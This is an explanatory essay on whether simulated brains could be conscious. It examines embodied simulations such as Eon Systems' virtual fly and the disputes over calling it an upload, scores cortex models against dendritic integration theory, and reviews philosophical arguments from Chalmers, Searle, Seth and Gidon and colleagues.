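This is a better test of re-entry than a simulation with no task, because the researchers could measure how losing re-entry affected behaviour. It shows that re-entry can bind features together, but not that a brain has to do it this way, since the researchers had designed the network around re-entry and phase. Edelman hoped that someone would eventually build a conscious artefact, but he did not regard these devices as conscious.

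### A virtual rodent with a cortex

The Human Brain Project developed the Neurorobotics Platform so that researchers could connect brain models to bodies without writing all the software themselves. *Evaluating Muscle Synergies With EMG Data and Physics Simulation* (2022) describes how the platform combines the NEST simulator with programs that simulate rigid bodies and muscles. Its Closed Loop Engine runs the brain and the body in fixed steps, and short scripts called Transfer Functions pass signals between them. One script might turn motor neuron firing into a muscle contraction, while another might turn muscle length into sensory input.

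According to *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation* (2022), the platform can run networks with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. At least in the version described in *Experimental and Computational Study on Motor Control and Recovery After Stroke* (2020), these are point neurons, which have no dendrites, and adding a body does not make up for that. In that study, a model of the spinal cord controlled the virtual rodent's muscles.

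*Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) describes a later version with a model of several brain regions. The researchers recreated a laboratory experiment in which a mouse, held in place, moves a joystick for a reward. They fixed the virtual rodent to the apparatus and let it move only three segments of its left forelimb.

The cortex can therefore have produced at most part of one limb's movement. The apparatus handled posture and balance, and the Transfer Functions determined how spikes became muscle commands. To find out how much the cortex contributed, researchers would have to silence it or shuffle its spikes and see whether the joystick still moved the same way.

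Kuniyoshi, Kuriyama and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model*, also included the thalamus. They linked their brain model to a simulated mouse's muscles and skeleton and ran both across several computers, including Fugaku. The same test would show what the model's cortex contributes.

### A worm and a fly

More complete loops exist for small animals without a cortex. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates the worm *C. elegans*. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes neurons with several compartments, a body with 96 muscles, and a fluid that pushes back as the worm swims. The concentration of food around the worm drives its sensory neurons.

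The centre says the model covers all 302 of the worm's neurons, but Bossard and colleagues call it a model of a sensorimotor circuit, so it probably covers only some of them. The team adjusted the strengths and delays of the synapses to match recordings. When they then altered the connections, the simulated worm moved differently. This is good evidence that the network contributes to the movement, but it does not show that the fitted connections match a real worm's.

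The best-known embodied fly comes from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that released a video of it in March 2026. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the fly's brain is an earlier model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 point neurons and 50 million connections from a map of an adult fly's brain. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints.

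The simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and sugar activates taste neurons. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. Two of these control steering, and another sets the walking speed. Controllers in the body, not the brain model, turn each command into steps, having already learned to imitate real flies. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

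The company acknowledges that its engineers chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and that the visual activity shown in the video has little effect on behaviour. The model also mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

### Was the fly an upload?

Eon's public claims were much bolder. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* quotes its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying that the video was "not an animation". One of Eon's own advisers, Kenneth Hayworth, said publicly that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

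In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that "upload" implies a faithful copy that would respond to new situations as the original fly would. He points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord coordinate movements such as walking, and that Eon simulated none of them. He also suggests that the video would look much the same if the simulated brain were replaced with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

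Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking can turn even noisy commands into normal steps. This weakens a test that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend, in which researchers give a brain model a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. The test works only if a faulty brain model would produce faulty behaviour.

Bing Wen Brunton's team made a similar point with a "digital sphinx", their name for a fly's body connected to a worm's nervous system. They kept the worm network fixed and trained an artificial network to translate its output into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that Eon used the same kind of training, but Eon's account describes ready-made walking controllers and links chosen by hand. The sphinx is therefore a reason for caution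 about realistic movement in general, but it does not directly test Eon's fly.

The published reviews of *The digital sphinx* also point out that Brunton's team had not tested their suggestion that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. Worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking.

Eon has conceded most of the factual points. Shiu, its head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of uploading. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that by this definition Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload before it had a body, as is any model that uses real wiring data. His argument is stronger, because the company did not indicate in its headline claim that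 the copy was partial.

### Does consciousness need a body with needs?

Eon's fly cannot be hungry or full. On one view, this alone would prevent it from being conscious. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth have developed versions of this view, which, like Mark Solms's account, starts from bodily feelings such as hunger. It adds that other experiences, including sight and thought, are built on these feelings. A system that does not have to keep anything within safe limits, as an animal does with its temperature and blood sugar, would therefore have no experiences.

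The claim about sight and thought is the most doubtful. Animals need food to see, but this does not show that seeing red depends on feeling hungry.

Dreaming is a problem for the view that experience requires action. In REM sleep, most of the muscles are paralysed and little sensory information gets through, but people often have vivid experiences. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had himself completely paralysed with a form of curare while colleagues kept him breathing, and he reported that he had been conscious throughout. In the 1950s, volunteers at McGill University lay for days in small rooms with frosted goggles over their eyes and cuffs over their hands, and many began to hallucinate.

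These cases show that consciousness can continue without movement or normal sensation. They do not refute the argument from needs, because the dreamers, Smith and the volunteers all had bodies that needed oxygen and warmth, and their brains still received signals from the heart, lungs and gut.

Surgery for severe epilepsy sometimes comes closer to separating cortex from body. Surgeons may disconnect most of one hemisphere but leave it in place with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that the disconnected cortex of awake children showed slow waves like those of deep sleep. The slow waves could mean that the isolated cortex was unconscious. But the operation also cuts the cortex off from the brainstem's arousal system, so the result cannot show that the missing body was responsible.

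A programmer could easily give a virtual fly a store of energy that falls as it walks and rises as it eats, and stop the network when the store is empty. Defenders of the argument from needs can reply that nothing is at stake for the program, since the programmer can reset the number or delete the rule. A robot that has to find its own charger is harder to dismiss, because its battery really runs out. Some defenders would still deny that the robot has real needs, because they think real needs depend on processes inside living cells.

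### Having a body now and having had one

Dreamers and paralysed patients grew up with bodies that moved. Their experiences show that consciousness can continue without action, but not that it could have begun without it.

In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a rotating apparatus. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same scene. The kittens that walked learned to use sight to guide their movements. The carried kittens did not avoid a visible drop or put out their paws as a surface approached, although they recovered after a few days of moving freely. The experiment shows that early movement affects how an animal uses its vision, but it does not show that the carried kittens saw nothing.

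A simulation could inherit some effects of a bodily history from the brain it copies. The map in Eon's model came from an adult fly that had used its legs and eyes. But Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, including Shiu, say in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) that this map lacks the molecular information needed to work out how the neurons fire and how they change with the animal's state. The map also leaves out much of the body. The Transmitter reports that a newer map adds the nervous system's connections with the body, and quotes the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson comparing earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". The Izhikevich–Edelman network inherits less than the fly model because its synaptic strengths developed from random noise.

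If a bodily history matters only because it shapes the brain, an accurate enough copy of that brain would not need a history of its own. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought history also matters in another way. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical copy of him by chance. He argued that the copy would behave just as he did but have no thoughts, because it had never encountered the things its words seemed to describe. His argument concerns thought and meaning, so it leaves open whether the copy could feel pain.

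## Do existing simulations meet the requirements of the theories?

None of the large simulations has all four features that the theories require. The only network with some version of each is the ring of 190 neurons that Whyte and colleagues built, which is by far the smallest model in the comparison. This is awkward for dendritic integration theory, because few people would believe that such a small program is conscious.

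In the table, "simplified" means that the modeller chose a rule or setting to replace the biological mechanism. A question mark indicates a doubtful entry.

| Model | Calcium spikes in apical dendrites | Thalamic gating of coupling | Closed thalamocortical loop | Sustained waking regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill–Tononi, 2005 | Absent | Absent | Present | Simplified |
| Izhikevich–Edelman, 2008 | Simplified (?) | Absent | Present | Simplified (?) |
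| Blue Brain microcircuit, 2015 | Absent (?) | Absent | Absent | Simplified |
| Allen visual cortex, 2020 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Simplified |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Simplified (?) |
| Whyte and colleagues, 2025 | Simplified | Simplified | Present | Simplified (?) |

### The doubtful entries

The dendrites in Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 model can fire their own spikes, but they have no separate calcium current to produce a long plateau. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, which models a brain signal linked to consciously hearing a sound, lists active calcium processes, separate compartments and bursts among the features that dendritic integration theory emphasises. Izhikevich and Edelman's model has the compartments, and some of its pyramidal cells burst when their dendrites receive input, so the entry "simplified"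 is generous but defensible.

The same model has nonspecific thalamic nuclei, but it has no rule that lets them open or close the link between dendrite and cell body. Including these nuclei is not enough to satisfy the theory. An earlier paper, *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research*, argues that experience requires the nonspecific thalamus to modulate the cells that encode sensory content.

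The Blue Brain circuit is marked "absent" for lack of evidence. Its builders did not fit the layer 5 cells to calcium spikes, but the cells do have ion channels along their dendrites. Anyone with the published cells could resolve the question by repeating Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann's experiment on them. The version that Borges and colleagues connected to a thalamus has the same layer 5 cells, but its entry for the loop would be "present".

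No entry in the last column is better than "simplified", because none of the models has a brainstem that keeps the cortex awake. Izhikevich and Edelman write that they simulated two of the brainstem's chemical systems, based on dopamine and acetylcholine. In their equations, dopamine controls how quickly synapses change, but they report no experiment in which they varied acetylcholine. The network's mixture of delta and alpha rhythms therefore can't be assigned to a waking state. The entry for the mouse cortex model is doubtful because its builders announced resting-state activity without a score for how well it matches an awake mouse's.

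Whyte and colleagues do give a measure of wakefulness, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between spikes:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals}}{\text{mean interval}}$$

The score is the standard deviation of the intervals between a cell's spikes divided by their mean. A cell that fires at regular intervals scores 0, and one that fires at random scores 1. The simulated cortical cells scored 2.4 with only background input, which the researchers describe as characteristic of a waking state. However, they had set the connection strengths so that the score would exceed 1, so the irregular firing was partly a design target. Bursts separated by long gaps also raise the score. For example, intervals of 5, 5, 5 and 85 milliseconds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 35, which gives 1.4. A cell in deep sleep, which fires in up states and falls silent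 in down states, could therefore also score above 1.

A better measure for dendritic integration theory would be whether signals combine across the compartments of a cell, which *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* emphasises. Of the models in the table, only Whyte and colleagues' has a variable that represents this.

### Would ten loops be ten minds?

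In Whyte and colleagues' ring, each of the ten thalamic cells forms a loop with its own pyramidal neurons. Together with their basket cells, they make up a group of 19 cells that has plateau potentials, thalamic gating and a closed loop. If the four requirements were sufficient for consciousness, one such group with suitable background input would seem to be conscious, and it would be unclear whether the whole ring was one conscious system or ten.

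Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argued in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that, for each theory of consciousness they considered, someone can design a tiny network that meets the theory's criteria but that nobody would want to call conscious. For example, if two-way signalling is sufficient for consciousness, then two neurons that excite each other are conscious.

They also designed a network of nine neurons to satisfy the dynamic core hypothesis, which requires activity that is both integrated and highly varied. The neurons form three groups of three, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Each neuron can be in any of $2^p$ states, which $p$ binary digits describe. The neurons in a group agree on the first digit by majority vote within 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, and so on, halving the time for each vote. The total time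 is

$$100+50+25+\dots+\frac{200}{2^p}=200\left(1-\frac{1}{2^p}\right)\ \text{milliseconds},$$

which is always less than 200. With ten digits, three neurons can settle on any of 1,024 shared states in that time.

Real neurons could not do this, because the tenth vote would have to finish in 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a spike. A program could do it, because the programmer can make its time steps as short as needed. The example is therefore a bigger problem for those who think a simulation could have a dynamic core than for those who apply the hypothesis only to brains.

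Requiring more neurons does not help by itself. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think this chain is more capable of consciousness than a chain of three. Requiring several cortical areas does not help much either, because three connected copies of Whyte and colleagues' ring would have only 570 neurons. A defender who says 570 is too few has to explain how many would be enough, and why.

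One response is to accept that the small network is conscious, perhaps very slightly. Herzog and colleagues attribute this view to Victor Lamme, who ties consciousness to feedback between cortical areas. It would have the strange implication that each setting of Whyte and colleagues' model produced at least 15 minutes of experience, since they simulated 30 seconds of activity at a time and generally averaged at least 30 runs.

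The view is strange, but that doesn't prove it wrong. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is not much larger than this network, and nobody can show that the worm feels nothing. But Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, point out that there are no clear cases of conscious and unconscious small networks to compare, so no experiment could show which small networks are conscious. They add that if small networks can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious parts, and the theory must explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness.

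### What the theory's proponents have said

Proponents of dendritic integration theory have mostly avoided the problem by not claiming that their conditions are sufficient for consciousness. In 2019, Aru and colleagues predicted that layer 5 pyramidal neurons are necessary but not sufficient for conscious processing in the cortex. Whyte and colleagues, who include Aru and Larkum, write that reverberating bursts in the loop "may be a necessary component part" of a general mechanism of awareness. They also attribute awareness to the whole circuit rather than to single cells. This rules out a lone pyramidal neuron but not the ring, which is a complete circuit of the kind they describe.

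They come closer to naming a further condition when they discuss large-scale brain networks. They speculate that studying how the cellular mechanism interacts with the layout of these networks could help show which large-scale conditions awareness requires. Their own model has only one cortical level, so it would probably fail such a condition. But they do not yet specify the condition, and a vague one would not exclude the three connected rings.

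Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) conclude in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* that theories that specify neurobiological mechanisms in detail need additional assumptions to avoid implying that a brain whose neurons had been separated could be conscious if its recorded activity were played back into those neurons.

If the requirements are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, an "absent" in the table is evidence that a model is not conscious, but a full row of "present" would not show that it is. Even an "absent" is not decisive, because the evidence comes from mammals and the theory's proponents allow that other architectures might support consciousness.

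Doerig and colleagues also warn against treating a model of one phenomenon as a model of consciousness. They say that a network of six neurons that reproduces binocular rivalry, for example, is only a model of rivalry. Whyte and colleagues' network does better, since it reproduces both rivalry and the detection of faint touches with the same parameters. But a theory of consciousness should also explain backward masking, which Whyte and colleagues leave for future work, and the change from waking to sleep, which they did not simulate.

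A deeper difficulty is how precisely to define the mechanism. If the theory requires only two coupled compartments, bursts and a loop through some gating structure, a small program can qualify. If it requires mammalian layer 5 neurons and a mammalian thalamus, no program qualifies, but the theory then cannot be applied to animals with differently organised brains. Doerig and colleagues raise this second problem for an older thalamocortical theory. They show a scan of a person with a greatly reduced brain volume who lives a normal life, and ask which properties of the ordinary thalamocortical system such a brain must share.

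Defenders of dendritic integration theory can reasonably reject part of this challenge, because Doerig and colleagues put a lot of weight on whether two systems produce the same outputs, while the theory is about how a brain produces them. But the small model is still a problem for the theory because it contains a version of the mechanism. To exclude the model, defenders have to explain what a real layer 5 neuron has that the model neuron lacks.

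### Processes inside the neuron

The fullest discussion of what might be missing is in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023). The paper is about large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, but two of its three arguments also apply to brain simulations.

The argument about sensory input applies least to these simulations. An animal perceives the part of the world that its senses and needs make available, whereas a language model receives only text. Aru, Larkum and Shine do not think richer input would be enough for consciousness. A person in a flotation tank has very little sensory input but remains conscious, and they take this to show that having a perceptual world presupposes a subject. On their view, the film shown to the Allen Institute's visual cortex model would therefore do little to meet the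 requirements for consciousness.

Their second argument is that mammalian consciousness depends on a very specific architecture, "more than simple connections between integrate-and-fire neurons". Language models have no pyramidal neurons with two compartments, no central thalamus and no arousal system. The same objection applies to simulations built from point neurons, even those with a thalamus. It is weaker against Whyte and colleagues' network, which has two-compartment neurons and a thalamus but no arousal system.

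The third argument concerns processes within cells. Most artificial networks leave out the metabotropic receptors involved in apical–somatic coupling, and Aru, Larkum and Shine suspect that much else inside the cell may matter too. Omitting such processes is reasonable if consciousness depends only on interactions between neurons, but they say nobody knows whether it does. If it doesn't, a program could reproduce the outward signs of consciousness but lack the processes that produce it.

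They illustrate the point with the Krebs cycle, the series of reactions by which cells extract energy from food. Software cannot replace it, because the cell needs real molecules. They claim only that consciousness might similarly be inseparable from its physical machinery, not that it requires the Krebs cycle. The analogy describes a possibility but gives little reason to believe it, since software clearly can do other things that brains do, such as adding numbers.

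Aru, Larkum and Shine think it extremely unlikely that current language models are conscious, but they say they are not arguing that only living systems can be conscious or that software could never capture consciousness. They explore the possibility that a program could be conscious in principle, but only if it reproduced far more specific computations than present ones do.

### Which omissions matter?

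Omitting a process from a simulation arguably matters only if it changes the relevant dynamics. Simulations usually leave out metabolism and hold the reversal potentials of ions fixed. A brain with enough oxygen and glucose keeps these potentials nearly constant by using energy to pump ions across cell membranes, so adding metabolism to the simulation might change the voltages very little. The omission would matter a great deal in a simulation of a brain short of oxygen.

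Farisco, Evers and Changeux give this reply some support in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024). They accept that a model may not need every lower-level detail to reproduce a higher-level property, and they cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that functional similarity is a matter of degree. But they also cite Rosa Cao, who argues that complex, integrated functions constrain the underlying parts more tightly than functions that divide into simple steps. If consciousness is an integrated function, fewer details may be dispensable than the reply suggests.

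Researchers can test whether a particular omission matters. For example, they could replace the coupling probability in Whyte and colleagues' network with a detailed model of the reactions behind a metabotropic receptor, and run the network with the same input. If coupling rose and fell as before, the simplification would be harmless for this purpose. If the two versions behaved differently, perhaps because the reactions also changed the cell's calcium channels, the simpler one would have left out something relevant.

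The reply also creates a problem for dendritic integration theory, because such a test depends on which dynamics count as relevant. If the relevant dynamics are average firing rates, which are enough to reproduce the switching in binocular rivalry, then dendrites are also a dispensable detail. To avoid this conclusion, the theory's defenders have to say that the exchange between dendrite and cell body matters even when the population would fire the same way without it. They would then need evidence that this exchange affects experience other than through its effect on firing. The anaesthesia experiments don't show this, because decoupling changes how the cells fire.

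The reply also assumes that dynamics are what matters for experience. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the physical processes themselves would reject the reply even if every simulated voltage matched a real one.

Farisco and colleagues rule out reproducing human consciousness with present technology, but they leave open an artificial form that differs greatly from it. They therefore recommend that anyone discussing artificial consciousness specify the kind or level they mean. By that standard, the claim that a model detects a touch and the claim that it feels one need separate evidence.

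### What the builders have claimed

To help researchers study consciousness, a simulation has to make predictions that hold in people or animals, but it doesn't have to be conscious. To claim that the simulation itself is conscious, a researcher also needs a theory that gives sufficient conditions for consciousness and a reason to think that simulated cells can meet them.

Izhikevich and Edelman wrote that they began with the thalamocortical system "because it is necessary for human consciousness". This does not imply that their network was conscious, because a necessary part of a conscious system need not be conscious by itself.

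Henry Markram hoped that Blue Brain would one day be conscious, but the project's 2015 circuit gives that hope little support. Thalamocortical theories require a loop between thalamus and cortex. The circuit lacks one, and adding more cortex of the same kind would not supply it.

Whyte and colleagues present their network as a way to connect mouse experiments with studies of human perception, and its predictions can do that whether or not the simulated ring has any experience. Their abstract is less clear than their method, because it refers to "perceptual awareness in simulations" when they measured only spikes.

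In its November 2025 release, the Allen Institute presents the mouse cortex model as a tool for studying consciousness and does not suggest that the simulated cortex is conscious. Even studying consciousness is an ambitious use for a model without active dendrites or neuromodulators. To test a thalamocortical theory with it, researchers would first have to add a thalamus and connect it to the cortex in both directions.

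## Would running the right computation be enough for consciousness?

A future simulation might include everything the theories require: active dendrites, a thalamus that gates them and a network that stays awake. Because it would still be a program, whether it could be conscious would depend on whether the right computation is enough for consciousness, as computational functionalism holds. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time. One of the most direct arguments against it comes from Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum. Aru and Larkum also helped found dendritic integration theory. Neither argument is decisive, but each makes the opposing view harder to defend.

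### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of someone's brain cells with chips that turned the same inputs into the same outputs. He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who thought that meaning depends on the brain's physical powers. Pylyshyn wrote that if Searle were right, the person would probably go on talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it, a consequence he found astonishing.

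Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, developed the idea into an argument about experience. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. His principle is that two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, provided that the description is fine enough to determine everything the systems could do. The argument goes as follows:

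1. Suppose that a robot with chips in place of your neurons has the same organisation as you but no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of systems between you and the robot, each with one more neuron replaced, which all have the same organisation and behave in the same way.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. It is implausible that replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience.
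5. If experience fades, a system in the middle sees a faint pink where you see bright red, but says and judges that it sees bright red. It is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything it experiences. This is implausible too.
6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore probably false.

A second argument adds a switch between a piece of brain and a silicon copy of it. If the copy produced an experience of blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would repeatedly change the colour a person saw when looking at an apple, without the person noticing.

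Searle imagined that as the chips went in, the patient would notice going blind and want to cry out, but would hear their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the new panic. This is a good answer to Searle, but the philosopher Ned Block has a simpler objection, which is that Chalmers's argument begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether experience can change while behaviour stays the same.

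Block's objection weakens step 5. People's reports usually match their experience, and when experience fades, as in falling asleep, their functioning changes too. A partly replaced brain would be the first case in which functioning could not change, because the thought experiment holds it fixed. Its reports would be the same whether or not its experience had faded. Chalmers claims only to have made his principle plausible, and he has at least shown that rejecting it has strange consequences.

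### What a replacement neuron would have to do

Step 2 assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does. A neuron's response depends on its past, so the chip needs a memory. If $s_t$ is its internal state at time $t$, $i_t$ its input and $o_t$ its output, then

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,i_t),\qquad o_t=G(s_t)$$

where $F$ and $G$ are fixed rules. The chip is an exact replacement if it gives the same outputs as the neuron for every possible series of inputs, including series that never occur.

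Dendrites make a neuron's computation harder to reproduce on a chip. In Shai and colleagues' simulated layer 5 cell, basal and tuft synapses had different effects, and only the two together produced a burst. A chip that received only the number of active synapses could not distinguish the two groups. It would have to track where and when each input arrived, but it could do this by solving the compartmental equation, so dendrites are not an obstacle in principle.

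The idea of replacing neurons with chips raises a difficulty for dendritic integration theory. A chip could match a neuron's output by looking it up in an enormous table, with nothing inside the chip that corresponded to a calcium spike. If Chalmers is right, a brain made of such chips would have the same experiences as the original, so consciousness would require the results of dendritic integration but not the dendrites. In 2022 Gidon and colleagues wrote that the theory is neutral on whether the dendrite's influence matters in itself or only because of the firing it causes.

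Molecules are a bigger problem. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) quotes an exchange in which Block mentions transmitters that spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and gap junctions that let many kinds of molecule pass directly from one neuron to another. Chalmers gives his first chip devices that detect and release chemicals, but once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, he connects them with a digital link. This preserves the organisation only if the link carries everything the molecules carried and no other cell was responding to them. For metabotropic receptors, the chip would also need to reproduce the effects of the chemical reactions they trigger, some of which last much longer than a spike.

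In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) points out that neurons can also influence each other through electric fields, without synapses. He argues that speed is part of function too, since a self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian does not do the same job as one that takes milliseconds. Speed matters most in a partly replaced brain, because the remaining neurons still run at their normal speed. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran much slower than real time, so no part of it could replace living tissue. But if a simulation includes the whole brain and its surroundings, everything slows down together and the relative timing can stay the same.

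Mitchell Porter, commenting on the essay, replies that simulating these processes only requires more detail. Parra answers that, past a certain level of detail, even some simple systems would take longer than the age of the universe to simulate. This is a serious limit only if consciousness depends on detail that fine, which Parra does not show.

Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material makes sense. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and a process that takes a millisecond longer is slightly different. He argues that these differences accumulate as chips replace more neurons, so there is no reason to think experience would stay the same. Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within the range of what the neuron might have done. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change with use, and that the effects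 of any differences compound over time.

In Izhikevich and Edelman's network, adding one spike changed the activity of every neuron. A tiny difference between a neuron and a chip could therefore soon lead to different thoughts. But ordinary noise constantly causes such differences in a living brain without ending experience. So although the accumulation of small differences is a good reason to expect experiences to change, it gives little reason to expect them to disappear.

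None of these problems refutes Chalmers's principle, because it applies only to systems that have the same organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires.

A program also differs more from a brain than a brain made of chips does. To address this, Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, then taking over each other's jobs until one person does everything by updating marks on paper. He thinks this system would still have experiences if the marks kept the brain's causal organisation. But neurons act on each other directly, whereas the numbers that represent simulated neurons affect each other only through a processor. Under integrated information theory, for example, this difference is crucial.

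### Storms and sums

One of Searle's objections to simulated minds is that a simulation of something usually lacks its effects. Nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to make them wet. Gidon and colleagues quote another version: "you could not digest pizza by running the program that simulates such digestion." On this view, a simulated cortex would calculate what conscious brains do without being conscious itself.

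The usual reply is that simulating some things reproduces them. A simulated calculator that adds 2 and 3 really gets 5, and a simulated chess player can really win a game. In these cases the result is a pattern of information, so any system with the right pattern has produced it. The objection therefore works only if consciousness, like wetness and unlike addition, is not reproduced by simulating it.

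Pylyshyn made a similar point about milk, which Searle had compared to the mind because he thought both needed the right biological causes. Milk is a substance, so its chemistry is part of what it is. Pylyshyn asked whether Searle thought the mind was a substance too, and which level of matter it needed, from cells down to elementary particles. The reply from calculation shows only that Searle's examples leave open whether consciousness is a pattern of information.

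Searle also attacked the reply's assumption that computation is a real feature of a physical system. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he argued that computation depends on how an observer interprets the system. An observer with enough freedom of interpretation could describe the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Functionalists answer that a real computer would have gone through different states if its input had been different, and that the wall has no such reliable pattern of responses. This answer makes computation depend partly on what would have happened with other inputs, and Gidon and his colleagues attack that dependence.

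One can reject Searle's conclusion without thinking that any clever program could be conscious. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) thought that classical AI, which manipulates symbols according to rules, was unlikely to produce a conscious machine, but that a system that mimicked the brain might.

### Biological naturalism

Searle called his position biological naturalism. He thought brains cause consciousness through their particular biological powers but did not say which ones. Anil Seth gives a more specific version in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive.

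Part of Seth's case is that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clear boundary between software and hardware. A program can move from one machine to another unchanged, but a neuron's activity alters the neuron itself, and the cell must also keep itself alive. Seth combines this with his view that the brain makes predictions mainly to regulate the body. He does not claim to have proved that computation is insufficient. He thinks current approaches are unlikely to produce conscious machines, but finds machine consciousness more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

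A functionalist can accept everything Seth says about hardware and conclude only that brains are hard to copy. A simulation could include the changes in each neuron and even its metabolism. Seth can reply, as Searle would, that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. The evidence cannot settle this yet. Every system known to be conscious is alive, has a nervous system and has a long evolutionary history, so we cannot tell which of these features matters.

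Godfrey-Smith also defends a partly biological view but doubts that life itself is necessary. He suggests that experience depends on the combination of signals between particular cells and large-scale electrical rhythms. In one experiment he describes, flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. When the researchers used a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, a faster rhythm in the flies' brains locked on to its flicker. This connects the rhythm to attention but does not show that the rhythm produces experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need hardware unlike present computers, though perhaps not living cells.

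Another exchange, in the comments on SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), is about the claim that living things construct their own data, whereas people design an AI system's sensors. The blog's author replies that natural selection gave him his senses and that he cannot choose how his visual system presents the world.

In 2025 Borjan Milinkovic and Aru proposed a middle position, "biological computationalism". They accept that brains compute, but argue that the computation is inseparable from the physical processes that carry it out. This view would rule out consciousness in ordinary programs without making life itself the source of consciousness. It depends on the claim that an accurate simulation leaves out part of the computation, which functionalists will dispute.

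### Replaying a brain

The 2022 thought experiment of Gidon and colleagues reverses Pylyshyn's. He replaced the biological material and kept the cause and effect between neurons, while they keep the material and remove the cause and effect. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while an imaginary device records every spike in her brain. The experimenters then do three things:

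1. They force every neuron to repeat its recorded spikes, overriding all other influences on it. She presses the button again.
2. They block all the synapses in her brain and repeat the replay. The neurons fire exactly as before.
3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and replay the spikes in both parts. They could go on cutting until every neuron was on its own.

Readers have to decide at which step, if any, she stops seeing green. If she stops at step 1, spikes alone do not cause consciousness, because her spikes have not changed. If she never stops, neurons scattered around the world can have a shared experience.

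SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* reports a Twitter poll by the researcher Anna Schapiro about a similar case, in which the recording comes from someone waving at a mirror. Seventy per cent thought the person would still see the wave during the replay, but only 28 per cent did once the synapses were blocked, and 24 per cent once the neurons were scattered. The poll shows that many people give cause and effect a role that their answer about the replay alone did not require, but it was informal and is not evidence about consciousness itself.

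SelfAwarePatterns would also stop attributing consciousness once the synapses are blocked, partly because the person could no longer form a memory of the event. Memory is a doubtful test of consciousness, since people under some sedatives respond to what is happening but remember nothing afterwards.

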